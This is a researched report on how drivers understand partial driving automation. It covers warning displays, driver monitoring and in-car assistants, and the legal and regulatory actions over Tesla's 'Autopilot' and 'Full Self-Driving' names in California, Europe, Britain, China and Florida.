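The first and last test drives each contained 20 events, and the automation suspended in four of them. The table shows how far, on average, drivers then strayed from the centre of the lane.

| Event | Full display, first drive | Full display, last drive | Basic display, first drive | Basic display, last drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
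| Fog | 0.30 m | 0.29 m | 0.43 m | 0.43 m |
| Sharp bend | 1.12 m | 0.64 m | 0.81 m | 0.65 m |
| Missing lane markings | 1.48 m | 1.01 m | 1.36 m | 1.14 m |

The full display made a significant difference only in fog. Drivers with either display got better with practice in bends and on roads without markings. In traffic jams, the full display did not significantly change the gap drivers kept from the vehicle ahead.

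Drivers with the full display scored higher on two of 12 questions about how the system worked. For example, they were more likely to know that it couldn't handle every bend (6.2 out of 10, against 4.3). They also rated their workload higher, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2. Their trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale between the two drives, while the other group's median change was zero.

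Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers find more information reassuring. That is a reason for caution, because the drivers' trust rose while they handled suspensions of the automation hardly any better. However, all of them had read a tutorial on the system's limits beforehand, so they had less to learn from the display.

Differences in warning time may also explain the uneven results. The warning was visible for about 20 seconds before bends, but for only three seconds before fog or missing markings. At 90 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in the three seconds the driver has to read the message. The researchers think drivers in fog reacted to the coloured cloud at the edge of their vision without reading the text.

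A car can predict its limit in a bend well ahead because a map gives the bend's radius:

sideways acceleration = speed² / radius

A car taking a bend with a radius of 200 metres needs a lateral acceleration of about 3.1 m/s² at 90 km/h and 2.0 m/s² at 72 km/h. Software can compare this with what the steering can deliver and recommend a speed. No similarly simple formula gives the distance at which a camera will recognise a grey lorry in fog. The researchers scripted the fog, so their display always gave the right warning, but a display in a real car might not.

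### When the confidence display is only sometimes right

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (January 2026), Lee and Pitts reported a simulator experiment in which 20 drivers decided whether to take over from a car that displayed the system's confidence with varying accuracy. The drivers made more correct decisions, and trusted the car more, when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability. The result is plausible, but the sample was small, and carmakers can't set a display's accuracy on the road as researchers can in a simulator.

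Even a fairly accurate warning system can give mostly false warnings if failures are rare. For example, if a car would fail in 10 of 1,000 difficult situations, and its warning appears in 90% of the failures and 10% of the other situations, it will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones.

| Failures per 1,000 situations | Correct warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
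| 10 | 9 | 99 | About 1 in 12 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | About 1 in 112 |

In the second row, the driving software has improved but the warning has not. The car is safer, but drivers have much less reason to believe its warnings and may ignore one that matters. Carmakers who improve the driving software therefore need to improve the warning as well.

*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* found signs of this "cry wolf" effect in an automated car that sometimes drifted out of its lane. When low-confidence notices perfectly matched the need to take over, fewer drivers responded late. Drivers were least likely to take over before the drift when the notices matched that need poorly and they couldn't see the cause of the trouble. Yet drivers judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, so a carmaker relying on customer satisfaction might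 not discover that a warning was unreliable.

The form of the warning can help somewhat. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues found that conveying three levels of confidence with both sounds and pictures may improve takeovers more than pictures alone. Sounds reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, but they make each false alarm more irritating.

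### Monitoring the driver

Another remedy, driver monitoring, checks whether the driver is paying attention rather than explaining what the car can do. Some cars detect force or touch on the steering wheel. Others track the driver's head and eyes with a camera, usually using infrared light so that it works at night. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a reminder, then adds sounds, and may eventually slow down.

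Driver monitoring can help even when the software doesn't detect its own weakness, because an attentive driver may see a lorry that the car has missed. This is a great advantage over a confidence display, but monitoring makes drivers pay attention without correcting what they believe the car can do. A camera that checked only where Craig Doty was looking could not have warned him that his car might not have detected the train.

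Field data show that drivers respond to monitoring, but they don't show that it prevents crashes. In IIHS's month-long Tesla trial, drivers learned to stop reminders from escalating, but all 14 had the same reminders, so the trial can't show how they would have behaved without any. IIHS's ratings of safeguards don't show whether monitoring prevents crashes either, because they grade its design.

Steering-wheel sensors can register a hanging weight as a driver's hands, and a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Detecting that the driver's hands are missing may not be enough to prevent a crash. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to IIHS, investigators found that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

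Cameras measure something closer to attention, but a glance at the road is still ambiguous. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* describes a hypothetical car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may just be doing as asked. To find out whether monitoring improves safety, researchers could randomly assign drivers to strict or lenient monitoring and compare how they respond to hazards that the driving system misses.

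### Errors that a clearer display did not remove

In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) tested whether a clearer display could overcome drivers' existing beliefs. Sixteen people who owned cars with adaptive cruise control drove a Volvo on a city highway in the Gothenburg area for about 45 minutes. The Volvo's Level 2 system was real, but its "Level 3 system" was a person driving from the back seat with hidden controls.

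Each driver used one display on the way out and another on the way back. One of the displays showed only the most important information, and the researchers designed the other to make the system's abilities and the driver's responsibilities more explicit. They recorded 64 errors and traced each to a main source by comparing video, what drivers said at the time and interviews afterwards.

| Type of error | Errors | Drivers | Sources |
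|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 37 | 5 | Expectations from media and other people (12), experience with other systems (12), misplaced trust in certain situations (11), unclear purpose (2) |
| Confusing the driving modes | 25 | 8 | Unclear purpose (24), experience with other systems (1) |
| Failing to do something necessary | 2 | 2 | Unclear purpose (2) |

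Of the 37 wrong or unnecessary actions, 19 occurred with one display and 18 with the other. Drivers confused the modes 10 times with the simpler display and 15 times with the more explicit one. Before the drive, the researchers had explained that Level 3 was available only on certain roads, but one participant still wanted to use it in the city because "I read about it". Another thought drivers could use it "anywhere, everywhere".

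Novakazi and colleagues conclude that preconceptions were a major cause of misuse and that interface design alone can't solve the problem. The conclusion about design is well supported for these two displays. The role of preconceptions is less certain, because the researchers had to choose one main source for errors that often had several. Five people made all 37 of the wrong or unnecessary actions, so the total reflects those five more than drivers in general.

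Unclear purpose accounted for 28 of the 64 errors, and a better design might still remove some of them. For instance, the drivers who failed to take over from Level 3 adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing two buttons. An instruction to press the buttons would probably have helped. Volvo also supported the study, and a carmaker has an interest in findings that put much of the blame outside the car.

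Some of the confusion made drivers too cautious. Several people kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road while Level 3 was on, and one said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time." These drivers lost the main benefit of the system but were in little danger, whereas the opposite mistake, letting go of the wheel at Level 2, is more dangerous.

A car can make some of a driver's mistaken beliefs harmless by preventing the driver from acting on them. If a Level 3 system won't turn on in the city, a driver who expects it to work there is annoyed but still has to drive. This protection is missing if a Level 2 system stays on in fog while the driver wrongly believes that it can see through the fog.

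### Assistants that talk

A talking assistant could explain a limit in more detail than an icon can, and answer questions about it. Google now offers its AI assistant, Gemini, in some privately owned cars, where it can draw on the owner's manual. This could be useful because so few drivers read it. But a manual describes the car in general, so an assistant would need live data from the driving system to tell a driver whether the cameras can see well enough through the fog ahead.

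Waymo's Gemini assistant has no access to real-time driving data, though passengers can ask it to have the car pull over, according to Waymo's description in Just Auto's *Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi*. Passengers can also use it to adjust the cabin or ask about their surroundings, and it operates independently of the system driving the car, according to Google's August announcement, *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026).

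Waymo seems to have anticipated that passengers might confuse the assistant with the driving system. The Hans India's *Waymo Tests Google Gemini as a Conversational Co-Pilot for Robotaxis* describes instructions from the testing stage that required the assistant to attribute the car's sensors to "the Waymo Driver", never to itself, and barred it from explaining or defending driving decisions as they happened.

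Careful wording may not be enough. In the position paper *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) argues that many assistants look and sound like the car itself although they are separate from the software that drives it. Hardin cites an experiment in which using different voices for driving and entertainment made no significant difference to trust. Hardin also cites research linking human-like assistants to greater trust and overreliance, but presents no new data.

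Experiments so far only partly answer how a car can show its limits while driving. In a simulated driving study with 232 people, passengers rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. This doesn't show that fluent explanations would raise ratings as much as errors lowered them.

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* studied how drivers of a Level 3 car respond to an assistant's takeover requests. When the assistant explained events only when asked, drivers complied less often if its information was 67% accurate than if it was 100% accurate. When it explained what was happening and why without being asked, accuracy made no significant difference to compliance. Unprompted explanations may have made drivers less sensitive to the assistant's mistakes. But complying meant relying on the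 assistant's warnings, and taking over is usually a cautious choice, so the result doesn't show that drivers trusted the automated driving too much.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied when an assistant should speak. Forty-one people wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated driverless car while watching the road or using a phone. On one set of rides, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. On the other, the car spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

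Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, but trusted it no more than the other. Better timing can apparently make an assistant less annoying without raising trust. Both versions used the same voice and wording, and nobody rode in a car that never spoke, so the experiment can't show the effect of the voice itself.

Hardin proposes a more direct test: telling some passengers during the ride how closely the assistant is connected to the driving system, and measuring their trust in the driving before and after. If passengers trusted the driving less after learning that there was no connection, they had probably been treating the assistant's fluency as evidence of how well the car could drive.

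## Rules on what makers may claim and must disclose

Drivers learn what a system can do partly from the names, advertisements and displays that carmakers choose. Governments can forbid misleading claims, make companies disclose a system's limits, or let courts decide who pays after a crash. California has pursued Tesla over its claims for more than five years. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars there, and can suspend those licences for misleading advertising.

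### California's case against Tesla

California's DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Both products were partial automation (Level 2), so the driver had to supervise them throughout. WardsAuto's *tesla faces sales pause in california amid autonomous probe* reports two formal charges in 2022. The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, perhaps because it revised them then.

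Tesla replied in December 2023 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers truthful advertising that doesn't mislead. It also argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and had implicitly approved both names by not objecting. The second argument bears on fairness to Tesla but not on whether the names misled drivers.

An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the companies they license, held a five-day hearing in July 2025. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

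The judge treated the two names differently, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. "Autopilot" was not plainly false, and Tesla had long said the word referred to aircraft systems that still need a pilot. But the judge placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. A reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention.

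The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, but 12% of respondents in the British survey by Moss and colleagues thought that the driver needed to pay no attention.

Tesla argued that the sentence about trips described its plans for the future, but the judge noted that the sentence was in the present tense. Tesla had also suggested that only "legal reasons" were holding back full autonomy. A buyer who believed this could dismiss every instruction to supervise the car as a legal formality.

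Tesla has relied heavily on its warnings, arguing in a court filing quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) that every buyer and driver would have seen repeated warnings that the car can't drive itself. The judge found a violation despite them, so a carmaker in California can't count on a disclaimer to make a misleading name lawful.

### The penalty and Tesla's lawsuit

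The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. Tesla called that "draconian", but the judge saw no reason to think the company would stop misleading people without such a threat. The judge decided against making Tesla compensate buyers, because the case had not established how much they had lost.

The DMV softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, which would have stopped production at Tesla's factory in Fremont, and gave the company 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month.

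In January 2026 Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. On 17 February the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV accepted the new name, although it still begins with the words the judge had called false.

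Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) for a one-time payment of $8,000 and now offers it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Electrek suspects a connection with the ruling because the change coincided with the DMV's deadline, but Tesla could have had commercial reasons for preferring subscriptions. Subscribers pay for what the system does that month, whereas the $8,000 was partly for what it was predicted to do later.

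Tesla sued the DMV in a complaint dated 13 February, four days before the department confirmed that Tesla had complied. Tesla wants the court to reverse the decision and restore its right to use the old names. According to KFI AM 640, Tesla objects that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also argues the department never showed that Californian customers were actually confused. The DMV has said it will defend the decision. No judgment seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

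The DMV produced no customer who had been misled, but it didn't need one, because the judge asked what a reasonable person could believe. The judge also considered surveys. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is fiercely critical of Tesla and doesn't give the poll's questions or sample size, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

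Research on names partly supports both sides. In the AAA experiment, almost everyone who received the "AutonoDrive" materials knew they had to supervise the car, which fits Tesla's claim that warnings work. But many still overestimated the car's ability to avoid collisions.

### California's law on names

While the case was still going on, the state legislature added Section 24011.5 to California's Vehicle Code, in force since January 2023. It forbids makers and dealers to name or market a partial automation feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe the feature makes the car autonomous, or that it has functions it lacks. The DMV can treat a violation as misleading advertising.

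The second prohibition could matter more than the first. Suppose that, after seeing an advertisement, viewers understand that they must watch the road but think the car will dodge a vehicle moving in from the side. They believe the car has a function it lacks, even though they know it isn't autonomous. The DMV could object if the advertisement's language led them to believe this.

No comparable federal statute covers the names of these systems. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising of any product. NHTSA looks for safety defects, so its questions about Tesla's public statements are part of an investigation into crashes in poor visibility. Smith writes that the accepted meaning of "self-driving" underlies several legal proceedings around the world. Those cases would be much harder to win if judges let each company define the term for itself.

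### Buyers who want their money back

Buyers can also sue over advertising, even if no one has crashed. A case in California concerns Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers say the statement persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work as promised. Tesla denies their claims.

In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of buyers of Tesla's self-driving packages sue as a class (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). She reasoned that Tesla's website was the main source of information about the packages, so almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on one had probably read the description there. She added that videos, news articles and word of mouth reinforced the message that full self-driving was coming, even when they left out the statement about hardware.

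An appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, and said the buyers couldn't show that everyone in the class had been exposed to the statement. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

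Lin's account is closer to how people form a mental model, because a buyer can pick up the claim from a friend who read it on the website. The appeals judges' worry was also legitimate, since a buyer who never encountered the claim in any form can't have relied on it. But few people would pay a lawyer to sue individually to recover $8,000, so if the ruling stands, regulators will have to do most of the policing of such claims.

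### Europe: approval before sale

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. In Europe, a public authority has to approve a car's systems before the maker can sell them, which gives regulators a chance to object to a system's name.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers supervised systems in Europe and in other countries that apply it. A maker seeking approval must not describe its system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. Consumer-protection authorities can also act, as France's did in June 2025 when it ordered Tesla to stop practices that included misleading claims about fully autonomous driving.

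When the Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026, it emphasised that this version was more restrictive than the American one. It added that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", which left drivers with an official statement that contradicted the name "Full Self-Driving".

In early October Tesla began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval in more countries. ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026) notes that Tesla had already renamed the system once before.

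The Dutch approval and the new European name came within six months of each other, while California took more than four and a half years to go from investigation to decision. A company that wants approval has a reason to settle a dispute over a name quickly, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. But a quiet name change comes with no published reasoning, so other makers don't learn exactly what the authorities found unacceptable. California's process, though slow, did produce a ruling on two specific names.

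### Britain's reserved words and China's instructions

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. Ministers can reserve words or symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and a company that uses them to promote anything else commits the first offence. The second covers communications likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. A list of reserved terms is easier to apply, but the second offence can also cover a misleading photograph or a newly invented name.

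The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve, and plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The British survey took place in March 2025, before the marketing offences were in force, so they can't explain the answers.

Letting companies use a word such as "self-driving" only for authorised vehicles could reduce undertrust as well as overtrust. People now use the word for both a supervised Tesla and a driverless Waymo, so it doesn't help them much to tell the two apart. Under the restriction, passengers would have some reason to trust a vehicle that a company advertised as self-driving. The word still wouldn't guarantee good driving, and the restriction wouldn't cover vague names such as BlueCruise.

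China's industry ministry called in carmakers in April 2025, after a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed in March, killing three people. The ministry told them to define the limits of their systems clearly and to avoid exaggerated or false advertising. According to reports of the meeting, companies should also avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", and describe these systems as assisted driving. Tesla now uses the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China.

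A list of banned words works quickly but becomes less effective over time. Companies can switch to a word that isn't on it, or keep a modest name and show a driver with both hands behind their head. Regulators would catch more of this by testing what viewers believe after seeing the whole advertisement, but that would take much longer.

### What makers have to disclose

A company can obey every rule against false claims without saying anything useful about its system's weaknesses, but other rules require it to disclose information.

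| Rule | What triggers it | What the company provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code, section 24011.5 | Selling a new car with partial automation, or adding the feature by update | A separate notice with the feature's name, functions and limitations | The buyer or owner |
| UN Regulation 171 | Seeking approval for a supervised system | Free information on its use, its limits and the driver's role | Drivers |
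| California's rules for driverless cars | Applying to put them into public service | Operating conditions and test evidence | The DMV |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle | Operating conditions, safety evidence and later incidents | The approval authority |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Certain crashes | A crash report, without total mileage | NHTSA, which publishes a version with some details removed |

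Regulators get the most detailed information, and much of it concerns driverless cars. People who supervise a Level 2 system need that detail more, but they get only general descriptions. A maker could probably satisfy California's Section 24011.5 by telling drivers that performance may be reduced in poor visibility. The law doesn't require makers to give a tested distance that drivers could check against the road ahead.

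Partial disclosure can also mislead. KFI AM 640 reports that Tesla's driver assistance had been involved in more than 2,800 crashes reported to NHTSA by 15 January 2026, while General Motors had the second-highest total, at 108. Those totals can't show whose system crashes more often because they don't account for miles driven, and companies also differ in how readily their cars transmit crash data.

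Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act would make the missing mileage data available. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating conditions. In it, the developer should explain why it expects the system to cope with hazards that have so far caused too few crashes to assess with a crash rate.

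Makers can object that detailed performance data would help their competitors. This is a better reason for withholding software designs or sensor settings than for withholding crash rates or the distance at which a system recognises a lorry in fog. A rule requiring crash rates in fog would also be harder for Tesla to meet, because it can't currently divide its fleet-wide data by weather. The company would have to gather or combine data in new ways, which would cost more than publishing existing figures.

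### The $243 million verdict in Florida

Liability law applies only after someone has been hurt, but a large damages award can change what a company does next. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

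In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury set compensation for the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the car too much, citing the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla answered that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

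The jury decided claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, not false advertising. Jurors could have blamed Tesla because Autopilot operated on a road it wasn't designed for, because it monitored the driver too loosely, or because of what McGee had been led to expect. The verdict doesn't separate these reasons, so nobody can say how much of the $243 million was awarded because of Tesla's marketing.

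The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Electrek, Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial and has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since. The amounts are unknown. Settlements pay injured people sooner, but they end a case before a jury can examine what the company knew and what its customers believed.

Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that Florida law sets that limit and that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The limit would cut the punitive damages to about $129 million, based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, and the total to about $172 million.

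A more general bill in Florida, from Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee on 13 March, but Leek could introduce it again.

### Free speech, innovation and the driver's responsibility

Tesla's free-speech argument is much stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". Since *Central Hudson* in 1980, the US Supreme Court has protected advertising only if it isn't misleading, so a false name gets no protection. When a name is only potentially misleading, American courts have often preferred requiring an explanation to banning the name. Tesla can argue that its warnings already provided that explanation.

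Whether an explanation is enough depends on what people believe after reading it. In the British survey, adding "(Supervised)" made people's mistakes less serious, but 44% were still wrong about the attention FSD needs. The longer name is therefore only a partial correction, even if a court were to accept it as sufficient.

The three attorneys general are right that damages can discourage innovation. A company that expects a $200 million penalty after a single death might hold back a feature that would prevent more deaths than it caused. That is a reason to think carefully about the size of awards, especially for systems with good evidence of a safety benefit. It is a poor argument against rules on names, since engineers can build the same system whatever it is called. A modest name could do harm only if it discouraged people from using a system that made them safer, and the safety benefit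 of supervised systems is still uncertain.

Drivers do bear responsibility. McGee took his eyes off the road to search for his phone at 62 mph, which was unreasonable even if the product's name confused him. If makers paid all the damages, drivers would also have less reason to be careful. The Florida jury divided the fault and gave McGee twice as large a share as Tesla.

But even if customers know what they are buying, they can accept a warning only for themselves, not for people outside the car. Benavides Leon was beside a parked car and had not agreed to anything. She couldn't read the manual, switch the system off or judge whether McGee trusted it too much.

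Makers are also better placed to correct mistaken beliefs than drivers, who can correct only their own and usually have much less evidence. Tesla can use crash records that no customer has to change a name, an alert or a restriction on where the system works across its whole fleet. This supports strict rules on what makers say, because describing a car accurately costs a company little beyond sales to people who wanted something the car couldn't do. Very large damages are harder to justify on the same grounds, because a jury has to work out years later which of many influences led one driver to look away.

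### Whether a new name changes what drivers believe

Experiments and surveys have shown that people believe different things about a system depending on its name. These studies mostly compare people's answers to several names at about the same time, but a regulator needs to know what happens to people's beliefs when a company drops a name they have heard for ten years.

Those beliefs may outlast the name. Someone who bought a Tesla with Autopilot in 2022 still has the car and the habits they formed driving it, and probably still calls the system Autopilot. Old videos and news stories also remain online. Electrek asked in February whether Tesla's changes would alter consumers' perceptions at all.

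A company can also rename a feature and keep marketing it the same way. After the California ruling, Tesla posted a video of a driver making espresso at the wheel. Tesla captioned it "Try it yourself" but noted in small print that the features required active supervision. Anyone who copied the driver would be misusing the car, whatever the features were called. Electrek reports that the video had 5.6 million views.

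Tesla renamed the system in Europe but kept the old name in America, so researchers could measure the effect of the new name by surveying drivers in both places and comparing how their answers change over time. Suppose the share of drivers who are wrong about the driver's duty falls from 44% to 36% in Europe and from 44% to 41% in America. The three-point fall in America would reflect news and other influences common to both places, and the new name might explain the other five points of the fall in Europe.

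To detect an effect of that size reliably, the researchers would need roughly 3,000 people in each of the four surveys. They would also need answers from before October 2026, which they can now get only from existing surveys. Even then, they could not be sure that the new name had made drivers more cautious, because it arrived in Europe with a more restricted version of the software and much publicity about regulators' doubts, and either could have had the same effect.
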